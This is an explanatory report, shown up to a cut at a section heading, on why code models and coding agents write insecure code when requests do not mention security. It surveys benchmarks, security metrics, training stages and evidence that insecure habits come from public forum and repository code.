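# Why code models write insecure code by default, and whether training can make them careful unasked

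## What does it mean for a code model to be insecure by default?

A code model is a language model that writes programs from a description in ordinary words. It is insecure by default if it tends to return code with a known security flaw when the request describes only what the program should do. The person asking often has no way to notice the flaw, because the program runs and does what they wanted. Many programmers now work through a coding agent, a model that reads a code repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project), edits files and runs tests over many steps. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used such agents daily at work.

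A user might ask a code model for a web page where visitors sign up with an email address and password and can later log in, without mentioning security. Researchers have given human programmers a similar task. One working answer saves each password in the database exactly as typed. Another generates a salt, a random value for that account, combines it with the password, and puts the two through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The database then stores the salt and the result, but not the password. At login, the program repeats the calculation on what the visitor types and compares the results.

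A functional test checks that the code does what it should. Here it would create an account, then check that the right password is accepted and a wrong one is refused. Both answers pass. More tests of this kind would not distinguish them, because the two programs behave identically for everyone who uses the page. They differ when somebody gets hold of the database, say from a stolen backup. With the first program, the thief gets every password and can try it on the same person's email and bank accounts. With the second, the thief has to guess passwords and hash each guess, and because of the salt, work on one account doesn't help with the next. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency's rules for login systems, requires a salted hash for this reason. It also calls for an adjustable cost factor, set as high as is practical, so that each guess takes more computation.

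### Three flaws

Security researchers sort flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE that numbers each type of flaw, or weakness class. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* that a weakness can lead to a vulnerability if an attacker discovers and exploits it.

SQL injection (MITRE's *CWE-89*) happens when a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so the database may run part of that text as a command. The safe version uses a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command.

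Path traversal, MITRE's *CWE-22*, happens when a program opens a file whose name came from outside the program and contains symbols that lead out of the intended folder. Safe code works out the file's full location first and refuses to open anything outside that folder.

Unsafe password storage includes the first sign-up form above, which falls under MITRE's *CWE-256*, and forms that use a weak hash. The safe version stores a salted hash from a scheme designed for passwords. A reversible encoding such as base64 is not a safe substitute, and MITRE rates its effectiveness as "None".

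None of these is exotic. SQL injection ranks second and path traversal sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

### Knowing about a flaw and avoiding it unasked

A plain request describes what the code should do without mentioning security. A security reminder is a sentence added to the prompt that asks for secure code, either in general terms or by naming the weakness to avoid. Unprompted caution means protecting against a relevant security risk, or warning of it, in answer to a plain request. A model shows unprompted caution if it hashes the passwords in a sign-up form, or if it stores them as plain text for a quick demonstration but tells the user to change this before real people sign up. Adding a login system to a script for renaming holiday photos doesn't count, because it addresses no relevant risk and gets in the user's way.

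Knowing about a flaw, avoiding it when reminded and avoiding it unasked are three different abilities. A model knows about a flaw if it can point it out when shown the code and asked. Researchers vary the prompt because they learn little about the other abilities by testing only one. Sun and colleagues tested knowledge by giving agents their own flawed code and asking them to review it for bugs. *BaxBench* (2025), a set of tasks in which models write the server side of a web application, has three prompts: one with no security reminder, one with a general reminder and one that names the weaknesses to avoid. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used only prompts without a security instruction, because these reflect ordinary use.

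The remedy depends on whether the model lacks knowledge or has an insecure default. If a model cannot recognise that storing passwords in plain text is a problem, it lacks knowledge that more or better material about security might supply. But a model that explains the problem well and hashes passwords whenever someone asks already knows enough for this task. If it still writes code that stores them in plain text when the request doesn't mention security, the problem is its default, and teaching it more facts about passwords may change nothing.

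### How researchers check the code

Counting insecure answers requires a security check as well as a functional test. The easier option is static analysis, which looks for known flaw patterns in code without running it. According to MITRE, a tool typically models how data moves through the program and searches for risky paths from a source, where input arrives, to a sink, where the program passes data to something like a database or the operating system. One such path carries text from a form field unaltered into a database command. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, labelled Python code secure only if it passed three static analysis tools.

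Static analysis is fast enough for very large collections of code, but it misses any flaw that matches none of its rules. Santos de Moura and colleagues recount a case from SecurityEval, an early benchmark. In code from GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in about 18% of samples, while people who read the samples found it in about 74%. A low flaw count from a static tool is therefore weak evidence of security, especially if nobody has read a sample of the code. Static analysis also raises false alarms, because safe code can resemble a flawed pattern.

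An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. In the web tasks that Sun and colleagues used, some tests send hostile input through the application's public interface and look for a visible effect, such as leaked records or the contents of a file outside the intended folder. Visitors cannot see any difference between the two sign-up forms, so the test for password storage checks the saved data for plain text or a weak hash. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that also relies mainly on running code, but uses a language model as judge for cases that no fixed test can decide.

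A successful attack confirms that a program has a flaw, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the program is safe, because a different attack might have worked. The share of programs that pass exploit tests is therefore an upper limit on the share that are safe.

Security tests are also useless on their own, because an empty function can pass them: it contains no SQL injection. Researchers therefore test the same program for both functionality and security. CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, supplies two reference solutions for every task, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both tests. The second shows that the task as written can be solved securely.

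### Three rates

Suppose a model answers 100 plain requests. Sixty answers pass the functional tests, so the functional pass rate is 60%. Thirty of those sixty also pass the security tests, so the secure pass rate, measured over all 100 answers, is 30%. The secure share of working code is the secure pass rate divided by the functional pass rate, or 50%. With *n* answers, of which *p* work and *b* both work and pass the security tests, the three rates are *p/n*, *b/n* and *b/p*.

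They can move in different directions, as three invented models show.

| Invented model | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| C | 90% | 45% | 50% |

Model B has a much higher secure share than model A, but it gives its users no more safe programs because fewer of its programs work. Model C gives its users 50% more safe programs than model A, but only because it is better at programming in general. Half of C's working code is still open to attack. C also produces more programs that work but are unsafe, 45 per hundred against 30 for A, and these are the ones people are likely to put into use. A training method that raises the secure share by breaking code, which might be how B was produced, does not protect users. Any claim of improvement needs at least two of the three rates.

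Papers use other names for the same quantities. *BaxBench* calls the secure pass rate sec_pass@1, and Santos de Moura and colleagues call it func-sec@1. They also use "functionality-security gap" for the functional pass rate minus the secure pass rate, and "conditional vulnerability rate" for the insecure share of working code, which is 50% for model A. The number after the @ sign is the number of attempts per task. With 50 attempts, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt both works and passes the security test. This is a fair measure of what a model can do at its best but a poor guide to what a user receives, since most people take the first answer, and picking the one safe program out of 50 requires enough skill that the user would hardly need the model's help.

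### Where training could tilt the model

Developers build a code model in stages, and a preference for or against secure code could enter at any of them.

Developers first train a model to predict text and code. One public collection for this purpose, The Stack, holds 6 terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages, according to Ji and colleagues. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as reproducing the patterns in their training data indiscriminately. A model could pick up a preference for insecure code at this stage simply because such code is common in the data. If most sign-up forms in the collection store passwords as plain text, the model is more likely to complete a half-written form that way, unless something earlier in the file suggests otherwise.

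Next, in instruction tuning, developers collect requests with good answers, such as "Debug this code" paired with corrected code and an explanation, and train the model to produce similar answers. These examples show the model what a complete answer looks like. When a request doesn't say whether to hash passwords, the sample answer gives the model practice in either taking that precaution unprompted or skipping it.

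Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the code model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the code model directly on the pairs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a stronger AI can also supply the judgments in place of people. The effect on security depends on how the better answer in each pair was chosen. A rater in a hurry may well prefer the shorter sign-up form even if it is less secure, but a developer could also assemble pairs in which the better answer is always the safer one. Preference training can also start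 before instruction tuning, and *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compares the two starting points.

In reinforcement learning with a reward from tests, the model writes programs, a computer runs them on tests in an isolated environment, and training makes the successful programs more likely. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes the usual reward as pass or fail and aimed at functional correctness. Both sign-up forms would get the full reward, so nothing in it favours the hash. It might even make the model slightly less likely to include the hash, since extra code has more chances to fail a test, but this is a conjecture and not a measured effect. If the reward included security tests, the two forms would be rewarded differently.

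The last two stages overlap in practice. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes how the developers of a model called AceCoder built preference pairs by comparing how many tests each program passed. Pairs made this way leave out anything the tests don't check, so if the tests check only whether a program works, the preferences don't reflect whether it is secure.

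A model's answer depends on its context, the text it works from, as well as its training. A coding agent loads existing files from the repository into its context, and those files can influence what it writes next.

### Four candidate explanations

The learned-habits explanation is that models write insecure code because the public code and tutorials they learned from contain so much of it; Lee and colleagues call training data the root cause. The unstated-intent explanation is that when a request doesn't mention security, the model writes the simplest program that meets the description, even if it could write a safer one. A third explanation, imitation of nearby code, is that a model follows the patterns already in a project, including its flaws. The fourth, rewards for function alone, is that training rewards code that passes functional tests and gives no extra reward for code that is also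 safe. Ji and colleagues raised this concern in 2024 about the benchmarks developers train towards.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same flaw. A model could learn the plain-text sign-up form from public code, and a reward for function alone could then leave it in place. But the explanations can be tested because they lead to different predictions. If flaws are learned habits, they should already appear in a base model. If they come from what users leave unsaid, a one-sentence reminder should remove most of them. If they come from nearby code, changing that code should change the answer even when the request stays the same. If they come from the reward, the share of working code that is secure should stall or fall during reinforcement learning on functional tests, and rise when developers add security tests to the reward.

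## How often is the code insecure when nobody mentions security?

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) was an early test of GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed short pieces of code. On programming prompts aimed at particular weakness classes, about 40% of its completions were vulnerable, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). The agents that researchers tested in autumn 2026 could rebuild large parts of a repository, and most of the code they wrote worked. But when the request didn't mention security, only about a quarter to three quarters of the working code was also secure. Much of that range comes from which tasks the researchers chose.

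### Completing one function

The longest series of measurements comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing and so can benefit from alarming results. For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), researchers wrote 80 functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, removed part of each, and left a comment describing what the missing part should do. One comment describes a query for all columns from a table of users where the ID matches the one provided. The prompt doesn't mention security, and a model can complete the function with a parameterised query or with code open to SQL injection. Veracode then runs its own static analysis tool on the result.

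The tasks cover four classes of weakness, with 20 tasks for each: SQL injection, broken or risky encryption methods, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so the text can run as code in another visitor's browser. In log injection, a visitor's text goes unaltered into the program's log, where it can pass for a genuine entry. Veracode picked these classes partly because its tool identifies them accurately, and partly because each task has at least one secure and one insecure solution. Its figures therefore measure how often models write secure code when an insecure solution is also available, not the share of all AI-written code that has a flaw, since plenty of code involves no such choice.

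In 2025, more than 100 models wrote secure code 55% of the time on average. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reports an average of 56%. Of the 11 models in the new round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Models built specifically for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so specialising in code made no real difference. Model size made little difference either.

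How often models write secure code depends heavily on the type of vulnerability. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models chose a secure solution in 86% of the encryption tasks and 82% of the SQL injection tasks, but in only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 13% of the log injection tasks. (These four rates average 49%, while Veracode gives 55% overall, so they are best taken as approximate.) Veracode's explanation is that a model can recognise an unsafe database query from the line itself, but to prevent cross-site scripting or log injection it has to work out where a piece of text came from.

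Veracode concedes that a model may be unable to tell which variables contain a visitor's text, and in this test the model sees only one function. The missing information might explain some of the low score, but a careful programmer who couldn't tell would probably neutralise the text anyway.

The other weakness is that Veracode checks whether code compiles but not whether it works, so there is no way to calculate what share of the working code is secure. Its researchers did read a small sample and found very few answers that were secure only because they failed to do what the comment asked.

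### Attacking programs that work

*BaxBench*, the set of web application tasks from the previous section, tests both whether code works and whether it can be exploited. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for web applications, in six programming languages (LogicStar, *Introducing BaxBench*, 2025). At its release in early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62% of tasks. *BaxBench* reports that, on average, the researchers could break into around half of the correct programs each model produced.

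More recent figures are better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives results for three runs of the 28 scenarios without a security reminder. Of the 84 programs, 73 worked, and no exploit succeeded against 51 of those, or 70%. The individual runs scored 65%, 70% and 75%, but each was small enough that one program changes its score by about four points. In one run, the security tests failed to finish for six of the 28 programs, so the true share of secure programs could be lower.

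SusVibes tests coding agents on feature requests in real projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built it for *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026) from commits (recorded changes to a project) in which open-source developers had fixed a vulnerability. For each task, they took the version before the fix and had an agent remove the vulnerable feature. A second agent wrote a request for that feature, describing only what it should do. The agent being tested gets the request and the rest of the repository, which averages 236,000 lines of code, and has to write the feature again. The project's own tests check whether the feature works. The security tests come from the commit that fixed the vulnerability, and people checked that each one tests for a security property rather than one particular fix. The current version has 186 tasks, all in Python projects, covering 79 weakness classes.

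One task was to write the password check in Django, a popular Python framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that it responds in about the usual time. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote a version that returned immediately. This version passed the functional tests, but the difference in timing could reveal which usernames exist.

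That agent had the highest functional pass rate in the study, 57%. Its secure pass rate was 11.8%, so only about a fifth of its working code was secure. The feature descriptions don't mention security, but Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents a general security reminder, so these were not quite plain requests.

Endor Labs, a company that sells a security tool for coding agents, runs new models on a 200-task version of SusVibes. It too tells the agents to follow security best practices. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a functional pass rate of 87.2% and a secure pass rate of 37.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had rates of 82.1% and 34.1%. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure.

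*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how current agents handle plain requests. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a large part of the repository. None of the 450 task descriptions mentions security, and exploit tests check whether the resulting code is secure. Six agents passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of tasks, but passed both the functional and exploit tests on only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of passing both, at 25.1%.

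Insecure code often comes from work that looks careful. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to write a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It read 11 files for context, wrote the code, tested it with 33 checks of its own, and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded data with a component that runs instructions hidden in that data. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same component.

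| Tasks and model | Source | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench*, three runs combined | *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | 87% | 61% | 70% |
| SusVibes with a general reminder, Claude Fable 5.1 | Haynes | 87% | 37% | 43% |
| SusVibes with a general reminder, GPT-6 Astra | Haynes | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 | Wu and colleagues | about 90% | 25% | about 28% |
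| LSCBench, GPT-5.6-Sol | Wu and colleagues | 89% | 25% | 28% |

SusVibes and LSCBench are both built from vulnerabilities in existing software, so this table doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do. The SusVibes tasks are features that human programmers first wrote insecurely, which means the original programmers' secure pass rate on them is zero. Comparing agents with people would require code that wasn't selected for its flaws.

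### What developers commit

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs these sessions and records which lines the agent wrote. For every commit, the researchers ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on the repository before and after the change. They counted a finding as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, in a file the commit had modified.

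Baumann and colleagues then compared three kinds of session. In 41% of sessions, which they call vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. These commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, almost four times the rate of 0.12 when the developer wrote all the code and used the agent only for help such as explanations or debugging. The rate was 0.15 when the developer and the agent both contributed code.

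This is good evidence that agent-written code in these repositories contained more of what Semgrep looks for, but weaker evidence that the agents were the cause. Developers chose when to hand over the work, and they may have done so for different kinds of code or in projects they cared less about. A third of the findings also come from one rule, which flags automated build scripts that refer to an outside component by a label its owner can later point at different code. That is a real risk, but it isn't a flaw in the program itself. And because the researchers scanned commits regardless of what the developer had asked for, the rates don't isolate requests that didn't mention security.

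Deng and colleagues randomly chose 200 publicly deployed web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They had AI agents audit the applications, then used further agents and human reviewers to check the reported problems. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications, and 1,186 in total. They audited only AI-written applications, so the study has no rate for human-written ones to compare with the 91%.

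### Why the figures disagree

An agent could introduce only one finding in every 2,000 lines and still fail three quarters of the tasks in LSCBench, because most lines give it no opportunity to make a security mistake and benchmark designers look for the places that do. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities that were hard to fix, with repairs spread over many files and lines in large repositories. The tasks in *BaxBench* are more ordinary, which probably explains some of its higher scores.

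The results depend just as much on which classes of weakness are tested. Veracode's spring average would have been about 84% if it had tested only SQL injection and encryption, and 14% if it had tested only cross-site scripting and log injection. Across the six models in LSCBench, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were both working and secure, compared with under 1% for tasks about exposing private information. Memory-safety tasks require checks such as whether a program is writing past the end of the space set aside for its data. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include protections that are part of general good coding, but rarely work out rules the request doesn't state, such as who may see which data.

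Differences between languages partly come from the kinds of vulnerability tested in each. C did best in LSCBench, at 30%, but nearly all of its tasks concerned memory safety. PHP came last at 10%, with tasks mostly about injection, access control and file handling. These scores therefore don't reliably rank how securely models write each language.

The rate of insecure code also depends on whether a study counts whole applications or the individual places where a flaw could appear. Suppose an application has ten such places, and an agent handles each one securely 80% of the time. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are secure is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. About 89% of such applications would have at least one flaw, close to the figure Deng and colleagues found, even though the agent handled most of the places securely.

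Static analysis and exploit tests can also produce different results for the same code, and the measured rate of insecure code can be too low or too high. Veracode's tool checks for one weakness class in each task, so code that passes may still have other flaws. An LSCBench task has almost seven security tests on average, and code that fails any of them counts as insecure. Static analysis can miss most of the flaws that human readers find, as the SecurityEval case in the previous section showed. But exploit tests can be too strict. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, explains that some SusVibes security tests require details of the original repair that an agent would be very unlikely to guess. Endor Labs excludes those tasks from its scores.

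Low scores on repository benchmarks probably owe more to the choice of vulnerabilities than to the size of the task. LSCBench presents the same vulnerability in tasks of three sizes. As the amount of code to write grew, functional pass rates fell, but secure pass rates were at least as high when agents rebuilt part of the repository as when they filled in a function. GPT-5.6-Sol's secure pass rate was nearly a third on the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that code surrounding a gap leads an agent to reproduce the original flawed version, while an agent that designs the whole module can choose its own checks, but they did not test this explanation.

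Finally, a score measures a model together with the software that runs it. Claude Fable 5 had a secure pass rate of 19.6% on Endor Labs' tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29% for the same model in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Veracode tested models without agent software.

### Has security improved?

Endor Labs' later results make it hard to argue that coding agents are getting better at writing code that works but not code that is safe. Compagna (2026) wrote this in *Is AI Coding Safe?* in April 2026, when the best secure pass rate on Endor Labs' tasks was 17.3%, and Veracode similarly says that security has stalled. The next table includes only models that ran in Claude Code. The first three rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) and the rest from Haynes. Where the sources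 don't give values for the last two columns, they are calculated from the first two.

| Model in Claude Code | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code | Working but insecure, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 11% | 14% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 15% | 20% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60% | 20% | 32% | 41% |
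| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 32% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% | 43% | 50% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the functional pass rate rose by 33 points, while the share of working code that was secure hardly changed. After that, the secure share tripled, which better programming alone would not explain.

Memorisation might explain some of the rise. The vulnerabilities in SusVibes are public, so a newer model may have seen the fixes during training. Endor Labs looks for signs of this and removes the solutions it catches, which cut Opus 5's secure pass rate from 46.4% to 32.4%. The table shows the corrected scores. Some memorised fixes may have escaped detection, but there would have to be very many of them to account for the whole rise.

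More importantly, every agent in this table had been told to follow security best practices. The rise could mean that newer models follow that instruction better, without being any more careful when nobody gives it. Veracode's tests contain no such instruction, and scores there have changed much less. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 51% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini set a record of 72% in October 2025, and nine months later GPT-5.5 led the new models with 68%. On 80 tasks, that is a difference of about three answers, which is too small to show a decline, but the new models did not improve on the record.

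Security has also improved on plain requests, but more narrowly. In its October 2025 update, Veracode found that newer models were somewhat better at avoiding SQL injection but no better in the other three classes. Java improved clearly over the following year, although it remained the worst language at 30%. In the July 2026 results, models that reason step by step before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for the others. On *BaxBench*, the secure share of working code rose from around half in early 2025 to 70% in the October 2026 runs. That is the largest improvement without a reminder, and it is based on 73 working programs.

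Newer agents write considerably more secure code on SusVibes when their instructions mention security, and probably somewhat more secure code for web applications when nothing mentions it. Veracode's claim that security has not improved is therefore too strong, though it still holds for cross-site scripting and log injection.

Users may not notice much benefit yet. Claude Sonnet 4 produced working but insecure code for 39% of the SusVibes tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 50%, because much more of its code works. Haynes estimates that reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, at half an hour each, would cost about $7,800 in engineers' time. Generating the code for the whole benchmark cost $672.

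## Did models learn insecure habits from forums, tutorials and public code?

Researchers who suggest a cause for insecure AI-written code usually point to the training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, warned that a model could pick up "bad habits" from public code, some of which is insecure. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* also traces the problem to pretraining data.

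Models plausibly learned insecure habits from forums, tutorials and public code, but much of the evidence is inferred from the code they write. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis by Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 C programs from nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes, which the paper attributes to similar training data. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) draws a similar conclusion after finding weaknesses in code from every model it tested. *Broken by Default* (2026) attributes memory-allocation flaws to patterns learned in training, because telling models to write secure code left them almost unchanged.

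All three findings have other possible explanations. Nine models might make the same mistake without having copied it, because the flawed program is the shortest one that does the job. A model that still produces a flaw when asked for secure code might not know how to avoid it. Researchers could get stronger evidence by tracing a particular flaw from its source into a model's answers, or by changing the training data and checking whether the flaw becomes rarer.

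### A file server copied for 15 years

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced a path traversal flaw in a few lines of code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on a server. The code serves files from one folder to any visitor. It adds the path in the visitor's request to the folder's location and opens whatever file is there, even if symbols in the path lead out of the folder.

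The earliest copy they found was posted in 2010 on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of code. It was unusually popular for a Gist, and 543 people starred it and 204 made their own copies. In 2012 a developer commented that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. Much the same exchange followed in 2018.

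By 2015 the code was also in Mozilla's community-written documentation for web developers, where it stayed until someone fixed it in 2022. In late 2015 someone posted it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That post's page has had more than 758,000 views, and its code was still vulnerable when Akhoundali and colleagues wrote their paper. On another Stack Overflow page, a developer suspected the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it, so readers assumed the code was safe. Several Node.js courses taught the same pattern.

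The developers who tested the code had good reason to trust it. They would normally have used a web browser or curl, a command-line tool for sending web requests. Both remove the symbols that lead out of the folder before sending an address, so the server never received the dangerous request and seemed safe. An attacker can use software that sends the address unchanged. As a result, the public record contains the flaw, correct warnings about it, and confident replies that the warnings were wrong. A model trained on these pages could have learned from all of them.

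Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub by keyword to see how far the code had spread, and found 40,546 candidate projects. Static analysis flagged 8,397 samples as suspicious, and the researchers could run 4,489 of those automatically. They placed a file with random contents outside the folder that each server was supposed to share, then tried to fetch it through the server. This worked in 1,756 projects. The real number is probably higher, since GitHub limits searches and many projects didn't start automatically. The researchers ran 30 of the most popular of these by hand, and nine were vulnerable.

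The researchers also asked each chatbot ten times to write a static file server without third-party libraries. When the request didn't mention security, 76 of the 80 answers were vulnerable to path traversal. When the researchers then asked the chatbots to make their code secure, 42 of the 80 revised answers were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of the 80 answers were vulnerable. The chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are now several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models.

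Even for those chatbots, the link to the 2010 snippet is circumstantial. The 56 failures are evidence against the idea that the models wrote insecure code only because nobody had mentioned security. But joining two paths and opening the result is the obvious way to write this program, so a model might do it without having seen the snippet. The ban on libraries made that more likely, because a developer would often use a library that already includes the check. The researchers measured whether an attack worked, not how closely each answer resembled the snippet. They say it is unclear whether GitHub projects or learning materials influenced the models more.

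### How insecure were the forums?

Researchers were worried about insecure code on Stack Overflow well before anyone trained a chatbot on it. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected 4,019 security-related Android code snippets from the site. They labelled some as secure or insecure by hand, classified the rest with machine learning, and searched for copies in 1.3 million Android apps. They found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

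In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined 1,429 answers about Java security and found that 644 (45%) were insecure. The share was the same among accepted answers, which the person asking had marked as the solution. It was 70% for questions about SSL/TLS, which protects connections between computers. Some of these answers contained code that accepted any certificate a server presented, which removes the protection against impostors.

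Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones, so votes didn't help readers avoid them. They also had about twice as many views and more near-copies elsewhere on the site. One likely reason is that someone who tries an answer sees immediately whether it works but can't easily tell whether it is safe. For instance, turning off a certificate check makes the error message go away.

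*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) found a much lower rate. It reviewed 72,483 Stack Overflow snippets that at least one GitHub project had reused. Only 99 (0.14%) were vulnerable, but those 99 appeared in 2,859 projects.

The main reason for the gap between 45% and 0.14% is that Chen and colleagues looked only at code that used security functions, while Verdi and colleagues looked at all kinds of code, most of which had little to do with security. The difference matters for models because when a base model completes a certificate check, its best guide is how other programmers wrote theirs, and the millions of harmless functions that sort lists or format dates are almost irrelevant. A model could therefore learn an insecure habit from a collection in which nearly all of the code is fine.

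These figures also depend on when researchers collected the data, because people keep editing answers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six security studies of the site with newer data, and four produced significantly different results. The findings of Fischer and colleagues held up. For C and C++, the newer data contained a higher proportion of vulnerable snippets, so corrections to old answers had not made the site uniformly safer.

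If a model learned insecure habits from Stack Overflow, its code should have flaws similar to those in the forum's answers. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, Java security questions from the forum. They ran the static analyser CodeQL on 108 of ChatGPT's code snippets and 108 from the forum's answers, and found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the forum's. The most common types of weakness were the same in both sets, in the same order, led by weak encryption and weak hashes.

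The individual flaws matched much less well. When each type of vulnerability was counted once per snippet, only 25% appeared in both ChatGPT's code and the forum's. ChatGPT never misused the starting value of a random number generator, a mistake that appeared 16 times in the forum's code. But it wrote passwords or keys directly into the program 36 times, compared with 20 times in the forum's code. These differences don't fit well with the idea that ChatGPT was repeating stored answers. It could still have learned general habits from similar code, but the questions might also explain the resemblance. Hamer and colleagues pasted in the full text of each question, which may have included the asker's own insecure code.

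### Do base models prefer the vulnerable version?

If insecure habits come from public code, base models should already have them. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,516 pairs of passages from public projects, covering 25 classes of weakness. Each pair contained vulnerable code and the same passage after developers had patched it. The researchers measured the probability that six base models assigned to each version, rather than asking the models to write code. The models had between 3 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

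A language model processes code as a series of tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. It gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, which is far too small to be convenient, so researchers add up the logarithms instead. For a passage of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the total log-probability is:

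log *P* = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ

The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a more likely passage. Perplexity is based on the same numbers but averages them over the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−log *P* / *n*)

A perplexity of 5 means predicting the passage was, on average, as hard as choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the code is more predictable for the model. Melo and colleagues also used a third measure, uncertainty, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

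One of their examples comes from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The vulnerable code began to process part of an array's description before checking that the array had a permitted number of dimensions. The patch moved the check to the top. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, one of the base models, gave these results:

| Version | Perplexity | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 4.98 | −300.22 |
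| Patched | 5.11 | −305.13 |

Dividing each total by the logarithm of the perplexity, and ignoring the minus sign, gives a length of about 187 tokens for both versions, as expected for a patch that only reorders the code. Length therefore can't explain the result. The totals differ by 4.91, and *e*⁴·⁹¹ is about 136, so the model gives the vulnerable passage about 136 times the probability of the patched one.

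That ratio reflects a small average difference, less than 3% per token over 187 tokens. Each exact passage has a probability below 10⁻¹³⁰, so in practice the model would write neither. It would write some other version of the code, which might or might not make the check in time. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the model would write the flaw 136 times for every time it wrote the patch.

### Testing the 92 per cent figure

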